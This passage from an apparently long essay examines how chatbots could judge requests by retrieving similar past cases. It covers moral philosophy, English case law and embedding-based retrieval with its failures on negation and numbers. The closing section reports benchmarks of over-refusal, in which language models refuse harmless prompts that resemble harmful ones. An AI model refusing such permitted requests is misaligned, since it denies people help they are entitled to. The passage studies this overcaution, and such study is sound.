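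The philosophers Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar call such a comparison moral consistency reasoning. Their main example is Jan Baalsrud, a Norwegian resistance fighter who collapsed at a family's door while fleeing the Nazis. The mother felt they had to surrender him, because the Nazis would murder the family if they found him there. Her son Marius asked what she would want a family in Oslo to do if he were the fugitive. She was appalled at the thought of that family giving Marius up. She could find no morally relevant difference between him and Jan, and she changed her mind without anyone having stated a principle.

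Campbell and Kumar hold that when people notice they have reacted differently to similar cases, they look for a difference that would justify this and test it on further cases. They apply this to an argument by Peter Singer. Most people think they must save a child drowning in a nearby pond even if it ruins their clothes, but not that they must give about what the clothes cost to feed a starving child abroad. One possible justification is that many other people could feed the starving child. To test this, Singer imagines bystanders at the pond who do nothing. If the duty to rescue the child remains, the presence of other possible helpers is not the relevant difference.

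This method can reveal which features are relevant without starting from a list of them. But it needs a second case that somebody has already thought of, so it cannot replace retrieval. It also doesn't determine which of two inconsistent verdicts to give up. Marius's mother, for example, could have concluded that the family in Oslo should surrender her son as well.

### Features that change sides

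Moral particularists, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the best known, think that sound moral judgment does not depend on principles. Their main argument is holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example about belief. If something looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you have taken a drug that swaps red and blue in your vision, the same appearance is a reason to believe it is blue. Looking red is then no evidence at all of being red, so the original reason has been removed rather than outweighed.

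Whether a feature counts as a reason, and how strongly, can depend on other features of the situation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose humour may be a reason to make it. If the remark would also offend, the offence may be a defeater, which cancels that reason. An appreciative audience may be an enabler, which must be present for the humour to be a reason at all. An unduly sombre mood may be an intensifier, which makes the reason stronger.

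When someone asks a chatbot for help with something secret, whether the secrecy counts against helping depends on the rest of the request. The words "without her knowing" count against helping in case A, but not in a question about planning a birthday party without one's mother knowing. If a woman asks how to open a bank account without her violent husband knowing, the secrecy is part of the reason to help, because she may be in danger if he finds out.

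No fixed weight for secrecy fits all three requests. Suppose that a system adds up weights to score how strong the case for helping is:

score = w₁·s + w₂·v

Here s is 1 if the request involves secrecy and 0 if it doesn't, and v is 1 if the person kept in the dark is violent and 0 otherwise. Secrecy changes the score by w₁ whatever the value of v. If w₁ is negative, as case A requires, secrecy also counts against the woman with the violent husband. A third weight for the combination solves this:

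score = w₁·s + w₂·v + w₃·s·v

If w₁ is −2 and w₃ is 3, secrecy lowers the score by 2 in ordinary cases and raises it by 1 when the other person is violent. But the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Twenty features form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and Dancy thinks there is no limit to the number of features that can matter on some occasion.

Similarity scores have a related problem. In Tversky's contrast model, a shared feature can only make two cases more similar. Secrecy therefore makes the woman's question more similar to case A, even though it is a reason to help her and a reason not to help in case A. A developer who gave secrecy more weight because it is morally important would make this false match more likely.

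Generalists accept that features interact but think principles are still possible, because rules may govern the interactions. Kant arguably thought that the happiness an act would bring someone counts in its favour only if the act is consistent with the moral law. This is a principle with a condition attached, and the weight w₃ works similarly. Dancy replies that if holism is true, any such principles would hold only by a "cosmic accident". A search tool can use these conditions even if this dispute is never settled, as long as someone knows them and there are few enough to write down.

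### Reasons that count by default

Holism without limits is hard to believe. If any feature can count either way in the right context, then pain seems no more closely connected to wrongness than the colour of someone's shoelaces. Dancy avoids this by distinguishing default reasons, which "arrive switched on", from those that something else in the situation must switch on. The pain an act would cause counts against it unless something cancels that, whereas shoelace colour matters only given some special circumstance, such as a promise to wear red laces.

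McKeever and Ridge (2007), in *Turning on Default Reasons*, argue that the distinction between default reasons and reasons that need an enabler does not describe a real difference between features. If pleasure counts in favour of an act except when the pleasure is sadistic, we could call pleasure a default reason that sadism defeats. We could equally say that pleasure becomes a reason only when it is not sadistic, so that it needs an enabler and is not a default reason. The two descriptions have the same implications in every case. McKeever and Ridge still think that a practical version of the distinction is tenable.

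Cullity (2002), in *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, defends a more moderate position, on which some features count differently in different cases and others always count the same way. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, gives a plausible example of a feature that always counts the same way: causing suffering to a non-rational being always counts against an act.

For a store of cases, the practical version is probably enough. A relevance judge could first check for features that usually matter, such as permission, harm and deception, and then ask whether anything in the situation changes how they count. This procedure fits Dancy's account of learning from cases, in which an earlier case can show how a feature might well matter in a new one, but not how it must. The judge would then use a retrieved case to work out what to look for.

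### Rachels's cousins

One way to find out whether a feature matters is to compare two cases that differ only in that feature. In 1975, James Rachels used such a pair to attack the belief that killing is worse than letting someone die. In both cases, a greedy man will inherit the family house if his young cousin dies before him, and he finds the boy unconscious in the bath. In the first, he turns on the tap and drowns him. In the second, the water is already running, and he does nothing while the boy drowns. Rachels judged the two men equally bad and concluded that the difference between killing and letting die has no moral importance in itself.

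Even someone who shares Rachels's judgment of the cousins can reject this conclusion. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, objects to the assumption that a feature makes the same difference everywhere, so that if it makes none in one pair of cases, it makes none in any. Values often don't add up this way. *The Significance of Value Additivity* gives the example of a knife and fork, which are very useful together but of limited use alone. Both cousins want the boy dead for money and could save him easily, which may make their conduct so bad that the distinction between killing and letting die makes no further difference. The distinction might still matter where the motives are decent, for instance between a doctor who gives a dying patient a lethal injection and one who stops a treatment the patient no longer wants.

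If the right verdict differs between two cases that are matched except for one feature, that feature matters, at least in that setting. A matched pair is weaker evidence that a feature doesn't matter, because when the verdict stays the same, something else in the case may be hiding the feature's effect.

This limits what we can learn from the Washington team's repository, because each of its variations also changes only one dimension of the seed case. Even if people want the same response to the mobile game company whether or not its advertisers collect data, data collection could still matter when a company with a health app asks a similar question.

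Kagan concludes that moral philosophers need a theory of how features interact before they can apply a lesson from one pair of cases to another. This partly supports the sceptics about analogy, because people can discover that a feature matters by comparing cases but need a more general belief to know where else it matters.

### R v Wilson

In 1994, a doctor found the letters A and W burned into Julie Wilson's buttocks. Her husband, Alan Wilson, told the police she had wanted his name tattooed on her body. He didn't know how to tattoo, so they decided he would use a hot knife. Prosecutors charged him with assault occasioning actual bodily harm.

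The trial judge believed he was bound by *R v Brown*. In that case, the House of Lords had upheld the convictions of men who injured one another in consensual sadomasochistic sex. It held that consent is no defence to causing actual bodily harm without a good reason, and that sexual gratification of this kind is not a good reason. The judge ruled with regret that Wilson's wife's consent was no defence, and the jury convicted Wilson.

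The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in February 1996. Its judgment, reproduced in LawTeacher's *R v Wilson (1996) 2 Cr App Rep 241* (2018), rejects any factual comparison with *Brown*. Julie Wilson had consented to the branding and instigated it, and her husband had no aggressive intent and wanted to help her acquire an adornment. Several Law Lords in *Brown* had mentioned tattooing as lawful when an adult consents, although it involves deliberate injury. The court could not detect "any logical difference" between tattooing and what Wilson did. It also refused to assume that a hot knife was more dangerous or painful than a tattooist's needle, because it had no evidence of this.

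The branding resembles *Brown* because it was a deliberate injury that the victim agreed to, but it also resembles a tattoo because it was a permanent decoration that someone asked for. To prefer the comparison with a tattoo, the court had to make a moral judgment that the purpose of the injury mattered and the instrument did not.

The court also reasoned that consensual activity between husband and wife in the privacy of their home is not a proper matter for prosecution. The two reasons lead to different results in other cases. The privacy of marriage might protect a couple who practise sadomasochism at home but not a man who brands a friend at the friend's request, while the comparison with tattooing might protect only the man.

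In *BM, R v* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered how far the comparison with tattooing extends. A tattooist had removed one customer's ear and another's nipple and split a third's tongue, all with consent and without anaesthetic. His lawyer argued that this was a natural extension of tattooing and piercing. The court disagreed because it regarded the procedures as surgery by a man without medical qualifications, which caused really serious harm and lacked the safeguards that protect patients, some of whom may be vulnerable or mentally ill.

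The judges admitted that it is hard to state a principle covering the activities for which the law accepts consent, such as boxing, tattooing and ritual circumcision. This is some evidence against the claim that people need a principle before they can use cases. But it shows only that judges manage without one, and their decisions may be less consistent as a result.

The 2018 judgment also shows how a summary can misrepresent a stored case. It describes *Wilson* in one short paragraph, which places the branding "during consensual sexual activity", although the 1996 judgment mentions no sexual activity. The summary also leaves out tattooing and gives only the privacy of marriage as the reason for the decision. Someone who knew *Wilson* only from this summary would think it much closer to *Brown* than it is, and would miss the reason that makes it useful in a case about body decoration.

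### When communities disagree about relevance

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on precedent holds that reasoning from past decisions works only where decision-makers broadly agree about which values matter. Legal education and the selection of judges produce more agreement than exists in the general population. English judges, for example, share a legal training and a body of law. Members of the public who judge cases for a chatbot don't share such a background.

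A contract with a surrogate mother resembles an agreement with a babysitter, because it involves paying someone for childcare. It also resembles an agreement with a prostitute, because it involves paying for the intimate use of someone's body. Both descriptions are accurate, and people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about which similarity matters more.

Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin, who wrote a history and defence of casuistry, suggest that people who disagree about moral theories may have to rely more heavily on the cases they agree about. This works well for the agreed cases, but agreement on a verdict can hide disagreement about the reasons for it. Suppose that everyone who judges case A wants the chatbot to refuse, half of them because the mother has not agreed and half because they think a chatbot should keep out of other people's accounts altogether. The store would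 record a unanimous verdict on A, but the two groups would disagree about T. A system that used A as a precedent for T would give the verdict one group favours, without anyone having decided that it should.

If people gave reasons with their verdicts, as the legal experts did in the Washington team's workshops, a developer could see the division. Somebody would still have to choose between following the majority's view of what is relevant and keeping separate verdicts for different communities. In the tattooist's case, the Court of Appeal thought that recognising an entirely new exception would require a value judgment on which society may be strongly divided, and that such a judgment was better left to politics than to a criminal trial. The developer of a case store makes such judgments when choosing which features a search should look for, often before anyone has noticed that people disagree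 about them.

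## Matching cases by text embedding

A developer who searches a case store by text embedding doesn't have to decide which features matter, because the search uses the measure of similarity that the embedding model learned in training. The model learned it mostly from data that has nothing to do with moral verdicts.

### From a text to a list of numbers

An embedding model is a neural network, often one adapted from a language model. It splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting list of numbers for each. Its layers then adjust each token's list based on the surrounding tokens, so that "power" gets different numbers in "power of attorney" and "power cut". The model combines the tokens' lists into one, often by averaging them, and usually scales the result to a vector of length 1.

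This final list is the embedding. It has the same number of entries for a short question as for a long story, typically no more than 4,096, as Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues note in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026). A single entry rarely has a meaning anyone could name, so developers compare whole lists.

Everything in a message can affect its embedding, including details irrelevant to the verdict. Prompt T, about the mother with dementia, shares 12 of its 19 words with case A, the secret look into a mother's account, but only five (my, and, me, how, I) with case B, the neighbour's post. The phrase "power of attorney", which does most to justify helping, makes up three of the prompt's 19 words.

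### Finding the nearest cases

Cosine similarity compares two embeddings x and y, each with d entries:

cos(x, y) = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … + x_d·y_d) / (|x| · |y|)

Here |x| is the length of x, the square root of x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d². The score is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The system embeds all stored cases in advance. When a new prompt arrives, the system embeds it, scores it against the stored cases and returns the k highest-scoring cases, its nearest neighbours. In a large store, an approximate index can save time by skipping most of the comparisons, but it may miss a close neighbour. The simplest way to decide is then to follow the majority verdict among the k neighbours.

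The embeddings below are purely illustrative. They have three entries each, and unlike real ones, the entries have meanings.

| Case | Mothers and banking | Getting into something private | Acting with the owner's permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| A | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 |

T and A both have length 3, and B has length √5, or about 2.24.

cos(T, A) = (4 + 4 − 1) / (3 × 3) ≈ 0.78

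cos(T, B) = (0 + 2 + 2) / (3 × 2.24) ≈ 0.60

The search ranks A above B, even though T and A differ on permission. With k set to 1, it returns only A, and a system that followed A's verdict would refuse to help.

### How training decides what is near

Developers usually train embedding models on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question, the model also gets other passages, which serve as wrong answers. Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss:

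loss = −log [ exp(cos(q, p)/τ) / Σ exp(cos(q, x)/τ) ]

Here q is the question, p is its partner, and the sum runs over p and all the wrong answers. The temperature τ is a small positive number that controls how much slight differences in similarity affect the loss. The loss falls when the question moves closer to its partner or further from the wrong answers. Researchers call training with this loss contrastive training.

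Suppose a developer pairs T with B, because people judged B a good precedent for T, and uses A as the only wrong answer. With τ at 0.1, the fraction inside the brackets is about 0.14, so the loss is about 2. Training could reduce the loss by tripling the permission entry in every embedding. T's similarity to A would then fall to −0.06, its similarity to B would rise to 0.80, and the loss would fall almost to zero. B would now be T's nearest neighbour, although the text of the cases would be unchanged.

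Training on questions and web passages would not have this effect. A page about logging in to a parent's bank account could reasonably be paired with either T or A, so training would do little to separate the two. The training pairs determine which differences between texts the model learns to ignore, and a general-purpose model was probably trained on few pairs of cases that people matched because the same reasons applied to both.

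An experiment on a much simpler task shows how strongly "near" depends on the training pairs. It used LIMIT, a test set from *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval* (Weller, Boratko and colleagues, 2025) that contains 50,000 short profiles of people and the things they like. Each query asks who likes one thing, such as quokkas, and exactly two profiles are right. In *On Strengths and Limitations of Single-Vector Embeddings* (2026), S, Agarwal and colleagues trained an existing model further on examples of this kind. The share of right profiles that appeared in its top ten results rose from about 1% to about 40%, but the same training cut its performance on MS MARCO, a standard collection of web searches, by more than 40%.

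### Case law grounding

Chen and Zhang use the distance between embeddings as a stand-in for relevance in case law grounding, the three-step method of retrieval, selection and decision. They reason that a case's description contains all the facts about it, so its embedding should reflect those facts. They also recognise that two cases may be close only because both mention the same names or places, while a relevant case is further away.

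They suggest correcting for this with "facets". A person or model supplies contrasting examples that differ in one respect, and the system compares embeddings only along the direction in which those examples differ. In the illustration above, two versions of a request, one with permission and one without, could isolate the permission column. T has a 1 in that column, which is closer to B's 2 than to A's −1. But someone has to think of permission first, so facets still require a decision about which differences matter, which embeddings seemed to make unnecessary. Chen and Zhang's prototype ranked cases by plain cosine similarity, without facets. Their first experiments, in 2023, used embeddings from text-embedding-ada-002, a general-purpose OpenAI model.

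Once the judge (a person or a language model) has selected the precedents, the system adopts the most common verdict among them and breaks a tie in favour of the case nearest to the new one. If the judge rejects every retrieved case, the system treats this as a tie among all of them and adopts the nearest case's verdict. For T, a judge who correctly rejected A and every other retrieved case would still get A's verdict.

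In experiments published in 2025, Chen and Zhang used two tasks, deciding whether to keep or remove a comment in a Reddit community and rating a post's toxicity from 1 to 5. The right answer was the one given by a particular group. The five groups were three Reddit communities and two sets of raters who differed in their experience of toxic posts. The participants were 35 Reddit users and 60 people from Prolific, a survey platform. The retrieval window was 15 cases.

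Deciding from precedents was significantly more accurate than deciding from written rules in four of the five groups. The improvement was 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points when people decided and 20.8 to 32.9 points when language models did. The exception was r/AmItheAsshole, a forum where people ask strangers whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Larger retrieval windows gave better results than smaller ones.

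The 2023 experiments examined the selection step more closely, using 156 crowd workers and the language model GPT-3.5. One task was again to keep or remove comments, and the other was to predict whether r/AmItheAsshole had judged a poster to be at fault. For each task, Chen and Zhang chose 48 hard cases, on which following the nearest neighbour, or the majority of the ten nearest, gave the right verdict no more than half the time. The table shows how often each method matched the community's decision.

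| Method | Who was at fault | Keep or remove |
|---|---|---|
| People, using written rules | 49.6% | 50.8% |
| People, bound by the precedents they selected | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| The same people, giving their own verdicts | 53.7% | 47.9% |
| GPT-3.5, using written rules | 62.5% | 70.8% |
| GPT-3.5, selecting precedents | 87.5% | 93.8% |

For people, the improvement over written rules was statistically significant only for comments. The evidence was weaker for r/AmItheAsshole, as in the later study, though the task there was different.

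### What the gains show about retrieval

These gains show that past cases helped, but the method could have worked even if many of the retrieved cases were irrelevant. Chen and Zhang report an "oracle" score as an upper limit on what selection could achieve. It counts a window as good if at least one case in it has the right verdict. With only two possible verdicts, this test is very easy to pass. Suppose half the stored cases have the verdict "keep" and half "remove", and the system picks cases at random. The chance that at least one of k cases has the right verdict is 1 − (½)ᵏ, which is 87.5% for three cases and about 97% for five. With 15 cases, only about one window in 33,000 would fail. A search that finds no relevant precedent can therefore still get a high oracle score.

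It is more informative to compare following all the neighbours with following only the selected ones, because selection would make little difference if nearly all the neighbours were relevant. On Chen and Zhang's hard cases from 2023, the majority of ten neighbours was right at most half the time, while GPT-3.5 was right about nine times in ten when it selected among retrieved cases. The neighbours evidently included useful verdicts alongside many misleading ones. Chen and Zhang chose these cases for their difficulty, so the 50% figure doesn't show how often embedding search fails in general.

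Even this comparison may overstate how many relevant cases the search found. People and models had access to the old verdicts while selecting precedents, and Chen and Zhang describe a precedent as a case that falls on the same side of the decision as the new one. Someone who already thought a comment should be removed could therefore mark the removed comments as precedents. The table gives some evidence that people did not do this, because their own verdicts were less accurate than those of the precedents they chose. There is no such check for GPT-3.5, and Chen and Zhang acknowledge that it may have been trained on posts from these Reddit communities.

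The participants also disagreed about which cases were precedents. Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance level, was −0.04 for fault and −0.07 for comments. But agreement on the resulting verdicts was above chance, at 0.13 for fault and 0.33 for comments. People could reach the same verdict using different cases, so an accurate verdict is weak evidence that the cases behind it were the relevant ones.

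The benefit of larger windows is similarly hard to interpret, because a larger window is also more likely to contain an irrelevant case with the right verdict. In a better test, researchers would ask people, without showing them the verdicts, which cases in the whole store are relevant to the new one, then count how many of those the search returned.

### How much one embedding can hold

Better training can help only if there is some arrangement of embeddings that puts the right cases nearest. Weller and colleagues proved that this is not always possible. They consider a store of n documents and require that every possible set of k documents be the top k for some query, with a gap of at least g between the lowest score inside the set and the highest outside it. If C(n, k) is the number of such sets, the embeddings need at least this many entries:

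d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 2/g)

Each set of documents needs its own query embedding. For any two sets, some document i is only in the first and some document j is only in the second. The first query must score i above j by at least g, and the second must score j above i by at least g, so the two query embeddings must be at least g apart. Only a limited number of points on a sphere in d dimensions can be that far apart, so the number of sets is limited too.

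A store of judged cases needs only modestly sized embeddings. With a gap of 0.2, which Weller and colleagues regard as roughly standard, the formula gives a minimum of 46 entries per embedding for retrieving any 15 cases out of 10,000. Practical needs are higher. When the researchers adjusted the embeddings directly to fit the answers, without any language model, they needed more than 18 entries to retrieve every pair from 100 documents, compared with a theoretical minimum of 4. But they extrapolate that 1,024 entries would be enough to retrieve every pair from about four million documents.

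Existing models did far worse on LIMIT than these figures would suggest, struggling to get even 20% of the right profiles into their top 100. On a version with just 46 profiles, the best model put fewer than 60% of the right ones in its top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 profiles together with the queries, answered all 1,000 queries correctly. BM25, an older method that matches words, was almost perfect on the full test. When the researchers replaced the items in the small version with synonyms, BM25's score fell by more than 89%, while the score of Qwen3, an embedding model, fell by 39%. Embeddings therefore capture more than shared words, though changes in wording still affect them.

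Later work has largely rejected the idea that embeddings are too short for LIMIT. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) proved in *ℝ²ᵏ is Theoretically Large Enough for Embedding-based Top-k Retrieval* that embeddings with about 2k entries can retrieve any k documents, however large the store. S and colleagues calculated that five entries would be enough for LIMIT, where k is 2. These results do not contradict the earlier theorem, because they allow the gap between right and wrong documents to be extremely small. Bangachev and colleagues addressed this weakness by showing that embeddings can achieve nearly the largest possible gap with a number of entries that grows only logarithmically with the store's size.

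Wang and colleagues showed in a revised version of their paper that the gap itself also cannot exceed about 1/√k in a large store if every set of k documents must be retrievable. For a window of 15, this limit is about 0.26, so a gap of 0.2 is possible. For k = 1,000, it is about 0.03. Weller and colleagues' minimum of 3,296 entries for retrieving any 1,000 documents out of a million assumes a gap of 0.2, which no number of entries could provide.

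The greater difficulty is learning to embed a new query well. In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) left the stored embeddings of 20 data sets unchanged and used the known answers to compute the best embedding they could for each question. On nearly all the data sets, these embeddings retrieved at least 95% of the right documents, but models that computed an embedding from the question alone rarely retrieved more than 50%. The benchmarks included BRIGHT, whose complex questions often share few keywords with the relevant documents. After further training, two models retrieved 96% and 98% of the right documents for the BRIGHT questions they had trained on, but only 15% and 25% for new ones. Wikum and colleagues accept that a different training method might narrow the gap.

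They also proved that some search tasks are hard to learn even though a small network could perform them perfectly. In these tasks, changing one keyword can completely change which documents are right. The proof covers methods that learn from averages over the training data, and the tasks are artificial. But a repository of near-copies is similar in that one changed detail can reverse the verdict.

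Some of these problems may come from compressing a whole text into one list of numbers. Multi-vector models keep a separate list for each token and match every token of the query with the most similar token in the document. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues proved in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* (2026) that single-vector models can need exponentially more storage than multi-vector ones when a document has to meet several conditions and can meet each in several ways. They also built a test of this kind of retrieval from 50,000 invented products. Multi-vector models did two to ten times as well as single-vector ones before further training, and about twice as well after it.

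The match between T and B has the same form. The owner must be unable to manage alone, whether because of dementia or a hospital stay, and must have given permission, either through a legal document or by simply asking. A multi-vector model could compare these conditions separately, but it would still have to learn that "gave me power of attorney" and "asked me to open his post" both count as permission.

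## Cases that look alike but call for different verdicts

An embedding model must also learn that nearly identical prompts can differ in the one respect that decides the case. Suppose one user asks how to get into his mother's bank account with her permission, and another asks the same thing without it. A search that ignores permission returns the second case as a false match for the first.

### How a decisive feature gets lost

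The decisive feature often takes up only a few words. Two prompts about a mother might be identical except that one ends with "She has agreed to this" and the other with "She has not agreed to this", a difference of one word. A parent who asks how to read a son's messages probably deserves a different answer if the son is 27 rather than 7, though the prompts differ by only one digit.

A long shared story makes the difference even smaller. Suppose, as a simplification, that an embedding is the average of one list of numbers per word, and that two prompts of equal length share a fraction p of their words. Let s be the average for the shared words, and a and b the averages for the words found only in the first or second prompt. The embeddings are then p·s + (1 − p)·a and p·s + (1 − p)·b. If s, a and b have the same length and are at right angles to each other, the cosine similarity is

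cos = p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

Two prompts that differ in three words score 0.97 if each is 19 words long, the length of T, and 0.9999 if each is 300 words long. Real models adjust each word's numbers to the surrounding words, so one "not" can have a larger effect, but in a long prompt it is still one word among hundreds.

Where a detail appears in a document also affects retrieval. In an experiment from *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025), documents scored lower when the sentence that answered the query came later and nothing else changed. *PosIR* (2026) reports that this bias toward beginnings is common among embedding models and that position bias grows with document length, though one model, NV-Embed-v2, was biased toward endings. A stored case that describes a mother's illness for a page and mentions the power of attorney in its last line could therefore be hard to find by that detail.

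Sometimes the decisive feature is missing from the text. If someone asks only "How do I get into my mother's online bank account?", the search might return A or the case of the father with dementia, depending on wording that has nothing to do with permission. No embedding can recover a fact that the user left out. A person would ask about it, and a follow-up question is one of the five types of response in the Washington team's repository. Stored cases can have the same gap, because people who judge a short prompt may fill in the missing facts with their own assumptions, which the record won't show.

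### Negation and numbers

Negation is a convenient test because one word can reverse a sentence's meaning without changing its topic. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) points out that the embeddings of "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" have high cosine similarity. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a sentence about polar bear DNA with a paraphrase and with a negated version. The paraphrase should be much closer to the original than the negated version is, but most general-purpose models failed even this example.

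A larger test, NevIR, uses pairs of documents that are identical except for a negation. Each pair comes with two questions, each fitting only one of the documents. A model passes a pair if it ranks the right document first for both questions, so random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A model that ignores the negation scores close to zero because it picks the same document twice. In *Reproducing NevIR*, van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025) tested 16 embedding models. Only GritLM-7B beat chance, with 39.0%, while OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large scored 22.6%. The language model o3-mini, which read each question together with both documents, scored 77.3%, so most of the failures came from the embeddings rather than unclear texts.

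More recent embedding models have similar trouble. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, had a language model edit documents to reverse one claim in each and leave the rest unchanged. They then ran a search on the same topic and compared the scores of the two versions. The table shows how often the original scored higher.

| Search method | Edits of less than 2% of the text | All edits |
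|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches words) | 83.9% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 58.1% | 56.0% |
| Jina embeddings v5 | 56.3% | 52.2% |

The two embedding models were close to the 50% expected by chance, and their scores for the two versions typically differed by only about 0.01. BM25 did much better, but not necessarily because matching words captures negation. An edit may remove a word in the query, which lowers the score whatever the new sentence means. TF-IDF, another word-matching method, passed only 2.0% of the time on NevIR. The edits were also imperfect. Two people checked a sample of 120, and one thought that only 58% of the edited documents had stopped supporting the original claim.

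The same weakness appears in medicine. Sahoo (2026), in *Negation is Not Semantic*, searched for biomedical documents that contradict an answer. Complex embedding-based methods had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.023, where 1 means a correct document always came first. A design built on BM25 reached 0.750.

Embeddings also represent numbers poorly. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested 13 models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question came with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% and 5%. On average, the models matched the question to the right answer 54% of the time (guessing would give 50%). The average was 52.5% for two-digit whole numbers, the form most ages take. The test used financial sentences, but a developer has little reason to expect better results when a verdict depends on whether someone is 17 or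 27.

### Look-alikes in case law

Judges cite the earlier decisions they rely on, so court decisions allow a test on real cases. In *CaseFacts*, Putta, Devasier and Li (2026) used a language model to turn summaries of 3,299 US Supreme Court cases into short claims about the law. They counted a case as relevant to a claim if the claim came from it or if a later check linked the two. To find decisions that had overruled earlier ones, they looked for contradictions between claims from different cases. They sampled pairs of claims at each level of cosine similarity and had a second language model judge each pair, given both case summaries. Of the contradictions it found, 95% had a similarity between 0.70 and 0.95.

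Pairs of claims that agreed had similarity scores close to those of pairs that contradicted each other. Half of the contradictions scored between 0.82 and 0.92, and half of the agreements between 0.90 and 0.93, so no cut-off would reliably separate a case that supports a claim from one that contradicts it. Most pairs of similar claims neither agreed nor contradicted each other. The model found contradictions in only 0.98% of the 199,203 pairs in the 0.70–0.95 range. The share of contradictions would probably be higher in a repository of near-copies, where experts choose the variations because they can change the answer.

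Some of these contradictions are probably false alarms. Putta and colleagues ran the same model on human-checked claims that were not supposed to contradict each other, and it reported contradictions in 4.5% of pairs. The sampling may also exaggerate how strongly contradictions cluster at high similarity. The claims form more than 25 million pairs, nearly all with similarity below 0.70, and samples of 1,000 pairs per tenth of the scale could easily miss contradictions that occur once in 10,000 pairs. At that rate there would be about 2,500 of them, more than the 1,946 found in the upper range. These extra contradictions would add to the missed matches but would not make the look-alikes any easier to tell apart.

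In *LegalPincite*, Rampisela, Olsen and Colavizza (2026) studied passages in which the Court of Justice of the European Union cites a particular paragraph of an earlier judgment. They removed the citations and compared 69 of the passages with about 471,000 candidate paragraphs, measuring how many of a passage's words appeared in the same order in each candidate. For about 67% of the passages, some paragraph without a relevance label overlapped more than any relevant one. This is partly because each passage has only a few relevant paragraphs among hundreds of thousands of candidates, but any search of a large store has the same problem.

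A paragraph counted as relevant if the court had cited it, or if two legal experts agreed that it contained the same rule, even if the wording differed. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.42, where 1 is perfect. The experts judged only the top ten results of an embedding search, so some of the look-alikes may be relevant paragraphs that nobody checked.

*A Study of Prior Case Retrieval* (Sha, Sivanesan and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of two judgments match when one cites the other. It used Indian Supreme Court judgments whose sentences carry labels such as "fact", "statute" and "ratio of the decision" (the court's reasoning). It compared 5,184 cited pairs with 5,181 pairs that matched a judgment with a look-alike, meaning a top result of a word search that the judgment had not cited. The study scored how much each kind of match contributed to the overall similarity.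 Matches in the court's reasoning contributed most among the cited pairs, with an average of 3.38, while matching facts contributed most among the look-alikes, with 2.35. Shared statutes scored almost the same in both groups (1.65 and 1.67).

Matching facts therefore don't establish that a case is relevant, but they do help to find relevant cases. A search by facts alone returned 20% of the cited cases in its top ten, compared with 16% for a search by reasoning alone, and facts had the greatest weight in a regression that combined several kinds of match. These results are compatible if shared facts help to retrieve relevant cases from the whole collection, and shared reasoning helps to select among cases with the same facts.

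A chatbot cannot copy this method directly, because the Indian searches began with finished judgments, which already contain the court's reasoning, while a new prompt has no verdict or reasoning yet. The closest equivalent is to compare the new facts with the reasoning in old cases. When Sha and colleagues did this by matching words, the top ten results contained only 11% of the cited cases.

### What legal labels measure

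Labels of legal relevance can be inconsistent. At the Czech Constitutional Court, staff describe each decision with keywords from a list of 713. Novotna and Harasta (2025), in *Retrieving Semantically Similar Decisions under Noisy Institutional Labels*, examined five decisions about whether the right against self-incrimination protects suspects from fines and other penalties for refusing to help collect DNA samples. A lawyer researching this question should find all five, but the keywords of any two overlapped by only 0.11 to 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 1. Novotna and Harasta blame staff turnover, a lack of formal rules and the rise of new legal issues. A test that used these keywords to grade search results would often count a good result as an error.

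They also estimate that two similar decisions in a typical year have a 93% chance of sharing no keyword. But their formula assumes that keywords are chosen at random, so it describes unrelated decisions better than similar ones. The five decisions are stronger evidence, although they concern only one legal question.

Even perfect legal labels would not measure moral relevance. Two of the five Czech decisions gave different answers to the same question, and a lawyer needs both. Courts cite some cases they decline to follow and others on procedural points. For example, the *Bosman* ruling on the free movement of workers is also an authority on when the EU court has jurisdiction. Rampisela and colleagues add that judges may have cited whatever a legal search engine ranked highest, in which case the labels partly record the results of an earlier search. The law has also disregarded features of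 great moral importance. Some overruled claims in *CaseFacts* describe enslaved people as property.

### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Language models can make a similar mistake without searching a store of precedents, when they refuse a harmless prompt because it looks like a harmful one. *XSTest* (2023), an early test of this, contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones made by changing the harmless ones as little as possible. One harmless prompt is about killing a Python process (stopping a computer program), and its harmful counterpart is about killing a person. The harmful prompts are needed because a model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the harmless ones.

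In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, tested six leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on prompts from ten public collections. The models scored almost perfectly on the classic collections of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* has been public for three years, so training on similar prompts may explain part of this success. The models still refused some prompts in other collections. Across all the prompts that were not clearly harmful, they refused about 4,500 times in some 42,000 replies, although some of those prompts were controversial rather than harmless.

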